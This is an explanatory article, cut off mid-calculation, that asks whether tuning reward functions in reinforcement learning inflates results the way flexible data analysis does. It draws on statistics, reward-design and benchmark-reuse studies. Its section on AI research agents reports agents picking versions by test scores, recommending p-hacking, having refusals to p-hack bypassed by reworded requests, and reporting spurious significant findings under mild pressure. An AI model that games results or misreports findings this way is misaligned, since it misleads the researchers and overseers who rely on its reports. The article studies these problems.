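# Reward tuning in reinforcement learning research: does it inflate results as flexible data analysis does?

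## Reward functions, task metrics and flexible analysis

Reinforcement learning trains a computer system by trial and error. The system acts, a rule called the reward function scores what it did, and a training algorithm adjusts the system so that high-scoring behavior becomes more likely. Engineers use reinforcement learning to teach simulated robots to walk and grasp, and AI companies use it to turn language models into assistants and to improve their reasoning.

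Designers seldom get the reward function right the first time. They train a system, watch it do something useless or odd, change the function and train again, and the paper that follows usually describes the version that worked. This practice is called reward tuning. Psychologists confronted a similar-looking habit in the early 2010s, when they recognized that analysts who chose their method after seeing the data could find statistical support for almost anything. Researchers disagree on whether reward tuning inflates results in the same way or is just a normal part of engineering.

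### A robot arm and a cube

In one example from *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), a comparison of automated methods for writing reward functions, a simulated robot arm has to pick up a cube and hold it at a target height for two seconds. At each time step, the simulation has a state, which includes the cube's position and the angles of the arm's joints. The arm's policy is a function that takes the state and gives a probability for every possible action, such as closing the gripper. The policy is usually a neural network, and before training its actions are close to random.

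The reward function assigns a number to each time step. For the cube it could be a sum of three terms, one for bringing the gripper close, one for lifting and one for keeping the cube at the target height, and the designer decides how much each term weighs. Training then pushes the policy toward a higher return, which is the total reward over an attempt with later rewards counting for less:

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

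Here γ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1. Small changes to it can greatly affect how much later rewards count. Suppose the arm needs 100 steps before it earns anything for holding the cube. With γ at 0.99, a reward at that point keeps about 37% of its value when discounted back to the start. With γ at 0.9, it keeps less than 0.003%, so holding the cube adds almost nothing to the return calculated at the start. Like the reward terms and their weights, the discount factor is therefore a specification choice, meaning a decision that defines the training problem or its evaluation.

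A training run is one complete training of the arm, from random movement to finished policy. Chance affects the network's initial weights, where the cube starts, and the random actions the arm takes to explore. A number called the seed fixes these random elements. Changing only the seed produces a different policy, sometimes a much worse one.

A researcher who trains one arm on each of two reward functions, then tests each arm on a thousand attempts, therefore measures the two arms very precisely but learns little about the reward functions. In *Why2Speak* (2026), a study of policies that can abstain from acting, the variation between training runs was larger than the measured differences between rewards. The paper concludes that the training run is the proper unit of comparison, and notes that many recent studies compare rewards with a single run each.

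### The reward and what the designer wants from it

Researchers use the reward to train the arm, but they judge the trained arm by how often it holds the cube up for two seconds, not by its return. An arm that succeeds in eight out of ten attempts scores 0.8. This score is the task metric, also called "fitness" or "benchmark score" in the literature.

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, made the separation formal. They were thinking about evolution, where reproductive success is the measure that counts and pleasure or hunger is the signal from which an animal learns. In the notation that reward designers now use, the best reward function is

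R* = argmax_R E[F(A(R))]

In the formula, R is a candidate reward function, A(R) is the policy that learning algorithm A produces when trained on R in a given environment, and F is that policy's score on the task metric. E averages this score over sources of randomness, such as the seed, and "argmax" picks the candidate with the highest average. In the original version, F scored the agent's whole lifetime, including the early period when it performed poorly, and E averaged over a range of environments.

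Because the formula includes A, the best reward depends on the learning context: the algorithm, its hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate) and the environment. The formula also doesn't require R to resemble F, and Singh and colleagues found a case where the best R does not. They put a simulated agent in a small grid world with food in one corner and water in another. The task metric rose by one for every time step on which the agent was not hungry. Drinking did not raise the metric, but the agent could not eat while thirsty. They tried 3,240 reward functions, each assigning a value between −1 and 1 to each of the four combinations of hunger and thirst.

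The obvious choice, a positive reward for being fed and zero for everything else, did very poorly. The best of the 3,240 reward functions gave −0.05 for being hungry and thirsty and −0.01 for being hungry only, with large positive values whenever the agent was fed. The extra penalty of 0.04 for thirst accounted for the improvement, and it had to be about that size. Rewards that made quenched thirst too attractive produced agents that drank a lot and ate too little. A designer would probably need trial and error to find that value.

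People who design rewards do carry out the kind of search the formula describes. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* describes the usual loop as proposing a reward, training a policy, evaluating its behavior and revising the reward, and mentions the field's joke name for it, "graduate student descent". Language models can now propose the rewards. In one run on a task where a robot arm presses a button, a language model wrote eight reward functions, and the policies trained on them succeeded between 0% and 89% of the time. The program kept the best reward and had the model revise it. Only one policy was trained per reward, so some of that spread may come from the random seed, though probably not all of it.

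Language models get their rewards differently. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict which answers people prefer, and its prediction becomes the reward. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program checks whether an answer is correct, which suits mathematics and code. Lambert (2025) points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that standard theory treats the reward as a fixed part of the environment, whereas in RLHF the designer has considerable control over it. RLHF also usually omits discounting of later rewards and treats a whole answer as one action. The task metric may be accuracy on a set of test questions, or the verdict of a human or automated judge.

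### How flexible analysis produces false positives

The other half of the comparison, flexible data analysis, starts with the p-value. The American Statistical Association's 2016 statement, *The ASA Statement on p values Context Process and Purpose*, defines it informally as the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed, if a specified statistical model were true. That model is usually the null hypothesis that the treatment has no effect. By convention, a p-value below 0.05 counts as "statistically significant". The calculation assumes that chance alone is at work, so p is not the probability that a result is due to chance, as people often think.

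If a treatment does nothing, a single test fixed in advance will still come out significant 5% of the time, which is the error rate researchers conventionally accept. A researcher who runs five independent tests and reports whichever one is significant has a 23% chance of a false positive (1 − 0.95⁵), and with fourteen tests the chance exceeds 50%. Trying several analyses and reporting one that reaches significance is called p-hacking.

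Real analyses of one data set overlap, so the simple formula does not give the actual damage. Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011), in *False-Positive Psychology*, estimated it by simulation. They drew random numbers for imaginary experiments in which no effect existed, normally with 20 participants per condition, and gave an imaginary researcher four ordinary freedoms. The researcher could:

- measure two related outcomes and report either one or their average;
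- test after 20 participants per condition, and add 10 more to each if the result was not significant;
- adjust for participants' gender, or look for an effect that differed by gender;
- run three conditions and report any two of them, or all three.

They repeated each scenario 15,000 times and counted how often at least one analysis reached p < 0.05.

| Freedom the researcher uses | False-positive rate |
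|---|---|
| Two outcomes | 9.5% |
| Adding participants | 7.7% |
| Gender adjustment | 11.7% |
| Choice among three conditions | 12.6% |
| Two outcomes and adding participants | 14.4% |
| Those two and gender adjustment | 30.9% |
| All four | 60.7% |

No single freedom in the analysis looks alarming, but together they make a false finding more likely than a correct null result. Even with a stricter significance threshold of 0.01, the false-positive rate is 21.5%. Checking the data more often also produces more false positives. A researcher who starts with 10 participants per condition and tests after each additional one, up to 50, finds a nonexistent effect 22% of the time.

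Simmons and colleagues also did this in a real experiment. They reported that 20 undergraduates listened to either the Beatles' "When I'm Sixty-Four" or an instrumental track, and that, after adjusting for father's age, the Beatles group was almost a year and a half younger by date of birth (p = 0.040). Everything in the report was true, but it left out that there had been 34 participants and a third song, that the researchers had checked the results after roughly every ten participants, and that they had collected ten measures besides date of birth and father's age. Without the adjustment for father's age, the p-value was 0.33.

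They did not attribute this to dishonesty. In roughly 30 articles they looked through, researchers who discarded reaction times as "too fast" used cutoffs of 100, 150, 200 or 300 milliseconds, among others. Each cutoff is defensible, and researchers who want a particular result will tend to find the cutoff that favors it the most defensible.

### When there was only one analysis

Gelman and Loken (2013) argued in *The garden of forking paths* that flexible analysis can be a problem even for a researcher who ran a single test. A researcher who fixes the plan in advance computes T(y; φ), where y is the data, φ is all the choices that go into the analysis (whom to exclude, what to compare, what to adjust for) and T is the resulting test. One who tries everything and keeps the best result computes T(y; φ_best(y)). Gelman and Loken thought a lot of published work was T(y; φ(y)), meaning that the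 researcher ran one test but chose its details after looking at the data, and would have chosen differently had the data looked different.

Choosing one outcome to test after looking at the data is no safer than testing them all and reporting only the strongest result. Suppose a researcher has two independent outcomes, looks at which shows the larger difference relative to its noise, and tests only that one at the 5% level. The test is significant exactly when at least one of the two would have been, so the false-positive rate is 9.75%, the same as if the researcher had run both tests and reported only the stronger result.

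One of Gelman and Loken's examples is a 2013 study by Alec Beall and Jessica Tracy, who reported that women at peak fertility were three times more likely to wear red or pink. Beall and Tracy told critics that they had set out to test one specific hypothesis drawn from earlier work. Gelman and Loken believed them but still thought the p-value meant little. Beall and Tracy had combined red and pink, but an effect in either color alone would also have fitted the theory. They counted days 6 to 14 of the menstrual cycle as fertile and compared them with all other days, while another paper in the same journal that year compared days 7 to 14 with days 17 to 25. They could also have explained a pattern that appeared among the internet volunteers but not the students. Given the data they had, each choice could have seemed like the only sensible one.

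Gelman and Loken defend faulting people for analyses they never ran. They argue that anyone who uses p-values has already accepted reasoning about hypothetical cases, because a p-value is a statement about data that did not occur. The American Statistical Association warned that readers need to know which analyses researchers had conducted. Gelman replied in *The problems with p-values are not just with p-values* (2016) that readers also need to know what the researchers would have done with other data.

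Gelman and Loken acknowledged limits to their argument. They said multiplicity does little harm where real differences are large, samples are big and measurement is good. They also thought that the most valuable analyses often come from repeated contact with the data, and that they could not have formulated their own best hypotheses beforehand. Where new data are easy to collect, they recommended exploring first and then repeating the study under a fixed plan. *The Statistical Crisis in Science* (2014), the version of their essay published in American Scientist, describes how Brian Nosek, Jeffrey Spies and Matt Motyl did this after finding a strong link between political extremism and seeing shades of gray as black or white. Based on that first result, a repeat with a large new sample had a 99% chance of reaching significance, but it gave p = 0.59.

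### Before the data or after

Reward tuning looks a lot like T(y; φ(y)), where the choice of analysis φ depends on the data y. A researcher watches a trained robot arm, makes a reasonable change to the reward, and would have made a different reasonable change had the arm behaved differently. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) applies the forking-paths argument to AI, where choices of prompt, model, sampling settings, retries, answer parsing and metric multiply into a huge number of possible experiments. Those choices leave the models themselves unchanged, whereas a new reward function produces a new policy.

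That difference is central to the analogy. In Rubin's summary, forking paths arise when researchers use information from their sample to decide which analyses to perform. They then run the test on the same data that guided the choice. In reward tuning, the researcher sees results y₁ from reward R₁, uses them to pick R₂, and trains again to get new results y₂. The paper reports y₂, which were produced after the reward changed. If the arm trained with R₂ presses the button in 89% of its test attempts, then a policy exists that did so. Flexible analysis, by contrast, can produce evidence for an effect that does not exist, such as a song making undergraduates younger.

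Deciding what to do before collecting the data can still inflate the error rate. In the simulation by Simmons and colleagues, the researcher who added ten participants per condition decided first and collected the data afterwards, but the error rate rose because the researcher added participants only when the first result was disappointing. They also listed, but did not simulate, the freedom to decide late whether early data belonged to a pilot study or to the experiment proper. Someone who tunes a reward has the same freedom. If R₃ gets a high score because of a lucky seed, the researcher can treat R₃ as the experiment and R₁ and R₂ as preliminary work that the paper may not mention. If the researcher also revises the task metric after watching the policy, that is a change of analysis in the psychologists' sense.

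The analogy therefore has to be tested for particular claims. If a paper reports a score for R_k, the last reward function tried, the test is whether new training runs on R_k, with fresh seeds and every choice fixed beforehand, would reach that score on average. If the paper also concludes that its method beats a rival, the test is whether the gap would remain after the rival's reward had been tuned for as many rounds.

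## The case that reward tuning inflates results

Researchers who consider reward tuning similar to p-hacking expect many published scores to fall when the agents are retrained, and many reported leads to shrink when the rival method is tuned as much. Readers assume a published score came from a single planned experiment. If a team tried eight rewards and kept the one that scored best, it selected for good luck as well as good design. Readers could allow for this if they knew about the other seven rewards.

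On this view, it makes little difference that a new reward produces a new policy, because the researchers still searched until they got a good result.

### Four freedoms and their counterparts

Simmons and colleagues simulated a researcher with four kinds of flexibility, and someone training a robot arm has a version of each.

| Data analyst | Reinforcement learning researcher |
|---|---|
| Chooses which outcome to report | Chooses which task metric to report |
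| Stops collecting data at a favorable moment | Reports the policy from a favorable moment in training |
| Leaves out a condition | Leaves out an environment |
| Adjusts for a covariate, such as gender | Adds a reward term or changes its weight |

The choice of metric most closely resembles flexible data analysis. A researcher could judge the robot arm by how often it holds the cube for two seconds, how quickly it gets there or how rarely it drops the cube. Choosing among these measures after seeing the results is flexible analysis as the psychologists define it, because the training runs are already finished.

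Choosing when to stop training resembles flexible data analysis less closely. Training software saves copies of the policy, called checkpoints, whose scores go up and down. Reporting the best checkpoint resembles ending an experiment while the result looks good, except that the best checkpoint is a usable policy. Testing it on new attempts would give a fair score for that policy, though not for what the reward function typically produces. Adding seeds is closer to what Simmons and colleagues simulated. A researcher who trains each method with three seeds, sees an unclear lead and adds two more does the same thing as the psychologist who adds ten participants.

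A researcher who tries a method on six tasks but reports only the four where it did well is leaving out conditions, as some psychologists have done in their studies. The statistical effect is the same in both fields, but the claim that the practice is common in reinforcement learning is made by analogy with psychology.

Reward terms matter most for reward tuning, and they are the hardest to match with a choice in data analysis, because a new term changes what the arm learns. Critics answer that the number of options and the noise in each score are enough to inflate results. Four optional terms, each absent or present at one of three weights, give 256 reward functions. Each function's score depends partly on the random seed, so a researcher who picks the function with the highest score is selecting partly for a favorable seed.

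### Forking without intent

Suppose the researcher first rewards the arm for lifting the cube, and the arm learns to toss it in the air. The researcher adds a penalty for fast gripper movements and trains again. The arm now holds the cube in 75% of attempts, and the researcher writes up the result. The researcher has tried only two rewards, and the second fixed an obvious fault in the first.

With another seed, the arm might have hovered beside the cube without closing its gripper, and the researcher would have added a bonus for contact instead. With a lucky seed, the arm might have reached 75% using the first reward, without any penalty, and the project would have ended there. Which of Gelman and Loken's forking paths the researcher followed depended on chance in the early runs.

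Chance also affects when the researcher stops tuning. Someone who revises the reward after every low score and stops at the first high one will tend to stop on a luckier run than usual, even if each revision is sensible and they never compare two rewards side by side. This follows from probability and doesn't depend on an analogy with psychology. The size of the bias depends on how noisy the runs are, and reporting new runs with the final reward instead would remove it.

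### How common the search is

The most direct evidence comes from research on self-driving cars. In *Reward (Mis)design for autonomous driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2023) reviewed 19 publications that used reinforcement learning for driving, most of them from leading robotics and machine learning venues. They picked ten for close study and wrote to the authors. For eight of these papers, the researchers described how they had designed their rewards. All eight had used trial and error, changing the terms or weights until the car drove to the researchers' satisfaction.

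Readers could see little of this. Only one of the ten papers fully described its reward function, discount factor, time step and the conditions that end an attempt. Knox and colleagues had to ask the authors for the missing details of the other nine. A reader who can't reconstruct the final version of the training problem can't tell how many versions came before it. This is a small sample from one field, and the evidence about other fields is weaker. Knox and colleagues suspect that they do the same, based on informal conversations with researchers.

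They also checked whether the published rewards favored a trip that goes well until the car crashes halfway over leaving the car parked. Nine of the ten papers gave enough information for the calculation, and in seven the crash earned the higher return. The researchers who used these rewards had been satisfied with the resulting driving, so watching trained policies had not exposed the problem. This doesn't prove that tuning caused the problem, since a reward written in one sitting could have the same flaw.

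Knox and colleagues worry that designing a reward by trial and error overfits it to the setting in which the designer tests it, including the algorithm and the length of training. They knew of no research on the consequences, but Booth and colleagues have since begun to study them experimentally.

They object to changing the problem so that a particular solution does better on it, but they accept some kinds of tuning. If watching a policy changes the designer's idea of what the task is, they think the reward should change too. They also accept tuning "shaping" rewards, which are extra hints that help a system learn, as long as the designer defines them separately from the reward that specifies the task. Eight of the ten papers used such hints, and none described the separation.

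### When only one method gets the tuned reward

That objection has most force when a paper compares methods. Researchers typically tune the reward while working with their new algorithm, then train an older algorithm, the baseline, on the finished reward. Knox and colleagues argue that this tends to favor the algorithm used during tuning, because the best reward for one algorithm need not be the best for another. Some invented success rates show how:

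| Reward function | New method | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| R₁ | 70% | 82% |
| R₂ | 78% | 79% |
| R₃ | 85% | 74% |

Researchers who tune the reward with the new method choose R₃ and report that the new method leads by 11 points. If they tuned with the baseline instead, they would choose R₁ and find the baseline ahead by 12 points. If each method gets its own best reward, the new method leads by 3 points.

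Suppose these figures are true averages over thousands of seeds, so luck plays no part. Another laboratory that repeats the comparison on R₃ will find the same 11-point gap, and more seeds will only make the result look more secure. Rerunning a single method brings down its inflated score, but rerunning this comparison won't shrink the gap. The only way to find the error is to tune the baseline too.

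Researchers may also look for a fault in the reward and try again when their new method fails, but accept a baseline's failure as a finding. The new method can then get ten rounds of tuning and the baseline none, even if nobody intends an unfair comparison.

The bias can also put a new algorithm at a disadvantage, if that algorithm is tested on a shared benchmark whose designers tuned the reward with an older one. Knox and colleagues based their argument for the bias on how tuning works and did not measure it. Their survey shows that the conditions for the bias are common, but does not show how many published comparisons it has distorted.

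### Cheaper attempts

A researcher who tunes rewards by hand has to write each one, start the training and study the results. That work limits how many rewards the researcher can try, and AI agents are removing much of it. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing to work on the central questions of two unpublished papers, whose authors graded the output. The agents did all the engineering without human help, but they made no substantial progress on the questions and showed poor judgment about what counts as publishable research. Changing a reward, retraining and checking the score is mostly engineering, so agents may be able to search through many rewards long before they can judge the value of the one that scores best.

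Companies that run online experiments have already seen the limit disappear. *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (Daley, Gorbachev and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that helps Meta's staff analyze tests of product changes. Trying another metric or time window used to take an analyst's time, but now it takes one request and a few seconds. In some sessions, the agent recommended p-hacking techniques such as removing days with unfavorable readings. Meta now audits sessions for p-hacking.

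Reinforcement learning researchers are still somewhat limited in how many rewards they can try, because each new reward needs a new training run. In experiments on already trained language models, by contrast, trying another configuration takes seconds and costs pennies, as *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* points out.

### What AI research agents do

AI agents may also select favorable results without being asked. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) tested Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, two systems that take a machine learning project from idea to finished paper. Both produce several versions of an experiment and use a language model to choose which to pursue or report. Researchers normally make such choices using training and validation data, and keep separate test data for one final check.

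Luo and colleagues took 20 projects and selected five versions of each, ranked from best to worst on training, validation and test data. Each system chose among the five versions ten times per project. They then reversed the test scores, so that the version with the worst training and validation results had the best test result, and had the systems choose again.

| | Before the reversal | After the reversal |
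|---|---|---|
| The AI Scientist v2 chose the best version | 82% | 31.5% |
| The AI Scientist v2 chose the worst version | 0% | 49% |
| Agent Laboratory chose the best version | 78.5% | 43.5% |
| Agent Laboratory chose the worst version | 1% | 10% |

"Best" and "worst" here refer to the training and validation results, which stayed the same. The systems could see the test scores and based many of their choices on them, which is how test scores become inflated. The AI Scientist v2 also tended to choose easy benchmarks. When it could see the best published score for each benchmark, 47% of its selections came from the easiest of five tiers, compared with 18% when it couldn't. But Luo and colleagues found no sign that either system trained on test data or deliberately reported the more flattering metric.

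They also tested whether a language model could detect this kind of selection. It was 53.5% accurate when it read only the finished paper, where guessing would give 50%, and 70% accurate with the logs and code.

Other studies suggest that whether an AI agent p-hacks depends heavily on how the request is worded. In *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026) write that AI research systems p-hack frequently and without human direction. They cite Luo and colleagues and *Do Claude Code and Codex P-hack?* (2026), by Asher and colleagues. The description fits Luo and colleagues' study better. According to Daley and colleagues, Asher and colleagues found that rewording a request can get around coding agents' refusals to p-hack, which means that the agents do refuse some requests. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026)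 likewise cites recent research showing that agents usually behave consistently under normal prompts but change when someone presents trying many specifications as a legitimate way to explore the data. A researcher who tells an agent to keep adjusting the reward until the arm works is giving a similar instruction, which is ordinary in engineering.

Even mild encouragement can lead AI agents to report effects that don't exist. In *Inference After Coding Agents*, Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026) simulated trials of a job-support program with 2,000 participants and no effect on any outcome. They told agents that the team needed one "compelling, defensible finding" and let them choose the outcome, the follow-up date and the participants to include. Four frontier agents reported a significant result between 54% and 98% of the time. GPT-6-Luna had the highest rate, with significant results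 on 97 of 99 data sets.

Gelman and Loken could only argue about what a researcher would have done with other data, but an agent can be reset and given other data. Gunsilius and colleagues did this thousands of times with GPT-6-Luna, using random subsamples of each data set. The agent's choice among possible analyses depended on the results. It chose the original analysis again 10.1% of the time when the subsample favored that analysis at least as strongly as the full data had, and 0.31% of the time otherwise.

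None of these agents was tuning a reward. Luo and colleagues' systems trained classifiers, and those of Gunsilius and colleagues analyzed fixed data sets, so the findings apply to reward tuning only by analogy. When Gunsilius and colleagues ran GPT-6-Luna's chosen analyses on new data sets with no effect, the results were significant only 4.1% to 5.9% of the time, about the rate expected from a valid test. The analyses therefore worked properly on data that had not guided their selection.

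## The case that reward tuning is legitimate engineering

Engineers who defend reward tuning argue that it changes the product, while flexible data analysis changes only a calculation. Adjusting for father's age in a psychology study doesn't change how old the undergraduates are, but adding a penalty for fast gripper movements and retraining changes how a robot arm behaves. If the arm used to toss the cube and now holds it, the product has improved. On this view, a reward function is a component like a gearbox, and a designer isn't expected to keep the first version.

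Searching over reward functions is also part of building an agent. Singh and colleagues tried 3,240, and trying fewer would probably just have given them a worse agent.

### A fixed target and a repeatable test

A shared benchmark sets the task metric before anyone starts tuning. If it counts an attempt as a success only when a cube stays up for two seconds, a researcher can't switch to a one-second rule after seeing poor results. This removes the choice of outcome measure, the freedom that most resembles p-hacking. The safeguard fails when researchers write their own metric or pick the benchmark after seeing results on several.

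Reward tuners can also follow Gelman and Loken's advice to explore first and then repeat the experiment under a fixed plan more easily than most psychologists can. A researcher with a simulated arm can retrain it on new seeds, while a psychologist with one data set would have to recruit new participants. But being able to repeat an experiment doesn't make a published score more reliable unless someone actually does it.

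### When one success is enough

Some claims need only one example. A mathematical proof is valid no matter how many failed attempts came before it. Similarly, if a team tries 200 reward functions and one of them trains a robot arm to tie a shoelace, the team has shown that a robot arm can do it, even if none had before. The 199 failures suggest that the task is hard, but they don't weaken that claim.

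A single success is stronger evidence of skill when luck is less likely to produce it. Random movement will almost never hold a cube at a set height for two seconds, but an arm with no skill will press the correct one of two buttons half the time. If a team trains ten such arms on the button task and gives each one attempt, it has a 99.9% chance of getting at least one success to film. A few dozen more attempts by the chosen arm would reveal its lack of skill. Once the team has tested the final arm thoroughly, on attempts that played no part in choosing it, the number of discarded rewards no longer matters for this kind of claim.

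### What happened when researchers reused test sets

Machine learning researchers have had a similar worry about image classifiers, programs that label pictures. They compare classifiers on a test set of images kept out of training. For years they adjusted their classifiers after seeing scores on the same test images, much as reward tuners adjust rewards after seeing an arm's success rate. A classifier can get better at those images without getting better at images in general, which is a form of overfitting.

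There were good reasons to worry that reusing test data would inflate results. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) describes an experiment in which an analyst overfitted to held-back data by measuring variables against it and then testing the finished classifier on it. *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (Feldman, Frostig and Hardt, 2019) gives the known worst case for problems with two possible labels. Someone who checks k classifiers on n test examples, choosing each classifier in light of earlier scores, can inflate the final accuracy by an amount proportional to √(k/n). With 1,000 checks on 10,000 examples, √(k/n) is about 0.32, which would be an error of tens of percentage points if constants are ignored.

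In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) tested whether this had happened by building new test sets for two heavily used benchmarks, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, following the original procedures as closely as they could. Every classifier did worse on the new images, by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet.

Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were probably slightly harder, which lowered accuracy. When they kept only the easiest ones, accuracy almost exactly matched the original ImageNet scores. If researchers had overfitted later classifiers to the old images, the lead of those classifiers over earlier ones should have shrunk on the new images. Instead it grew. Each point of improvement on the old CIFAR-10 test set went with about 1.7 points on the new one, and the ranking hardly changed. Chance couldn't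 explain the drops either, because a test on 10,000 images measures accuracy to within about one point.

Also in 2019, Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues avoided the question of harder images in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* by studying 120 competitions on the platform Kaggle. Contestants see their scores on one part of the test set during a competition, and their scores on the other part decide the final ranking. Most competitions split the test set at random, so neither part is harder. The two scores agreed closely. Even among the best entries, any overfitting typically inflated accuracy by less than one percentage point, and most exceptions were competitions with tiny test sets or non-random splits.

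Researchers have proposed several explanations for why reusing test sets caused so little overfitting. Feldman and colleagues proved that the worst-case overfitting shrinks as the number of possible labels grows, though this has no obvious counterpart in a task where a robot arm either holds the cube or drops it. Blum and Hardt suggested that researchers respond mainly to clear improvements on the best score so far, and so learn little about the quirks of the test set.

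This second explanation is weaker when a benchmark has many criteria, as Allouah and Duchi (2026) showed in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* With one ranking, a developer learns only from new records, but more criteria provide more information because far more entries can be the best at something. They attacked four language-model benchmarks using only the feedback a leaderboard might release. When the leaderboard showed only new overall records, the attacker's entry came first on the reused questions but not on held-out ones in 49% of trials. This rose to 95% when the leaderboard showed the task scores of every entry that no earlier entry had beaten on every task. These attacks were deliberate, and the paper leaves open how often the problem occurs in ordinary development.

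The most relevant study for reward tuning is probably *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, by Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026). They trained 36,000 image and language classifiers, covering eight models on each of five benchmarks, and compared choosing a model's settings by its score on separate validation data with choosing them by its score on the test set. Choosing on the test set raised average scores by between 0.08 and 2.8 percentage points. When every model got this advantage, only 2 of the 40 models changed rank, and the top model stayed the same on all five benchmarks. However, 18 of the 40 changed rank when only one model got it.

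So repeated testing doesn't always ruin a result, and equal tuning seems to protect comparisons quite well. But none of these studies trained anything with a tuned reward. Fregonara and colleagues drew their settings at random, and warn that tuning by hand, where each try builds on the last, could inflate scores more. Reward tuners often work by hand, and they watch the arm as well as its score, which gives them more information than most leaderboards give. Reinforcement learning can also be much noisier. The CIFAR-10 classifiers typically varied by 0.2 to 0.3 percentage points between runs, whereas in *Why2Speak* the variation between runs was larger than the differences between rewards.

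### Do tests that nobody ran count?

Critics of reward tuning borrow Gelman and Loken's premise that the analyses a researcher would have run on other data can undermine the one they did run. Mark Rubin of Durham University disputes this premise, and has compared it to making a choice in this universe and then having to account for other choices in alternative universes.

In *An Evaluation of Four Solutions to the Forking Paths Problem*, Rubin (2017) still accepted that forking paths raise the false-positive rate under the Neyman-Pearson approach, which judges a test by its performance over many imagined repetitions of the study. Three choices that depend on the sample create eight possible tests, which he calculated would raise the rate from 5% to 33.66%. But in *Type I Error Rates are Not Usually Inflated*, Rubin (2024) argued that the higher rate usually applies to a claim the researcher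 never made.

*p-Hacking Inflates Type I Error Rates in the Error Statistical Approach* (Rubin, 2026) describes a researcher who gets p = 0.061, removes an outlier, gets p = 0.032 and reports only the second result. For Rubin, the 9.75% false-positive rate of two independent tests applies to the claim that at least one of the two null hypotheses is false. The researcher claimed only that the second one is false, and if the study were repeated many times with outliers always removed, that test would give a false positive 5% of the time. Similarly, if officials test 20 athletes for drugs and publicize only the one positive result, that athlete's test is no less accurate.

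Gelman and Loken would probably answer that Rubin has imagined the wrong repetitions, because this researcher would have kept the outlier if the first test had been significant. The two positions also differ on the earlier case, in which a researcher has two independent outcomes, A and B, and tests whichever shows the larger difference. Suppose there is no effect on either outcome. In repetitions that always test A, it is significant 5% of the time. But readers only hear about A when it showed the larger difference, and 9.75% of those reports are significant. Readers need the second figure to judge how far to trust such reports.

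Rubin now concedes part of this. He accepts that p-hacking inflates error rates in the approach of the philosopher Deborah Mayo, who counts the search as part of the test. He denies it only for an approach that considers only the inference the researcher reports. He also accepts that hidden results can mislead people about broader claims. If a researcher tests 20 colors of jelly bean and finds a link with acne only for green ones, the green result keeps its 5% error rate on his account. But hiding the other 19 results can make the claim that jelly beans cause acne look much better supported than it is.

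Researchers can test whether reward tuning has inflated a result, rather than argue about it, because they can carry out Rubin's repetitions by retraining with the final reward on new seeds.

### Four kinds of claim

Once developers have tuned a language-model system on benchmark examples, it becomes unclear what the final score stands for, as *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out. The same goes for a tuned reward, and a good part of the disagreement disappears when researchers spell out what they are claiming. A paper can make:

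- a capability claim: this system can do the task;
- a comparative claim: this method beats that one;
- a causal claim: this component produces the gain;
- a general claim: the result holds in other settings.

Suppose a team builds a robot arm with a memory of its last second of movement. They tune the reward for ten rounds with the memory switched on. Then they use the finished reward to train two other systems for comparison, one with the memory removed and one that uses an older algorithm. The last column below gives the success rate each system would reach with a reward tuned for it, which the team never tried. The figures are invented and represent true averages over many seeds, so the differences are not due to chance.

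| System | Team's reward | Its own tuned reward |
|---|---|---|
| New method with memory | 85% | 85% |
| New method without memory | 60% | 79% |
| Older algorithm | 68% | 83% |

Robot arms trained this way hold the cube in 85% of attempts on average. Anyone can check this capability claim by training and testing more arms, and it holds whether the team went through ten rounds of reward tuning or a hundred.

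The evidence that the new method beats the older algorithm is much weaker than the reported 17-point lead suggests, because 15 of those points come from using a reward that suits the new method.

The causal claim has the same problem. Researchers often test a component by removing it and measuring the drop in performance, which here is 25 points. But the team chose the reward terms while watching an arm with memory. They may have added a penalty for jerky movement, which an arm can avoid more easily if it remembers how it was just moving. With a suitable reward, the arm without memory comes within 6 points of the arm with memory.

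The table provides no evidence for the general claim. Every figure in it comes from one simulated arm and one cube, and reward weights that work for a light cube might fail with a heavy one.

An engineer who needs a working arm for one specific job only has to show that the arm can do it. In that case, it seems right to measure the arm's performance and ignore its history, as defenders of reward tuning argue. A paper that introduces a new method usually also compares it with a rival and credits some component for the difference. Those claims need extra work, however well the final arm performs.

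### Where the two sides disagree about facts

Some of the remaining disagreement is about how noisy training is. If the gap in scores between good and bad rewards is much larger than the variation across seeds, the reward that scores highest is usually the best one. If the gap is small and the researcher tries many rewards, luck will often determine which one scores highest.

The two sides also make different assumptions about what researchers do. Defenders point out that a team can retrain its agent with the final reward before publishing and can tune the baseline as carefully as its own method. Critics doubt that many teams do either. Knox and colleagues' survey of driving research doesn't settle this, because it didn't measure how much teams tuned their baselines.

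It is also unclear how often a reward tuned for one algorithm and environment still works with another. The engineering defense depends on a task metric that stays the same throughout tuning. Keeping the metric fixed is easy when the task is to lift a cube to a set height, but harder when a person or another model has to judge a language model's answers.

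## How much choosing the best reward overstates a score

Suppose a researcher writes 20 reward functions for the robot arm, trains five arms with each and publishes the highest average success rate. If another laboratory trains new arms with the winning reward, their success rate will probably be lower. How much lower depends on how much training runs vary, how much the rewards really differ and how many rewards the researcher tried.

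### Twenty equally good rewards

The bias is largest when tuning achieves nothing. Let all 20 rewards have a true score of 0.60, meaning that arms trained with any of them succeed in 60% of attempts on average over all possible seeds. Individual arms vary around that average with a standard deviation of 0.10. An average over five arms varies less, and its standard deviation, called the standard error, is

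s = 0.10 / √5 ≈ 0.0447

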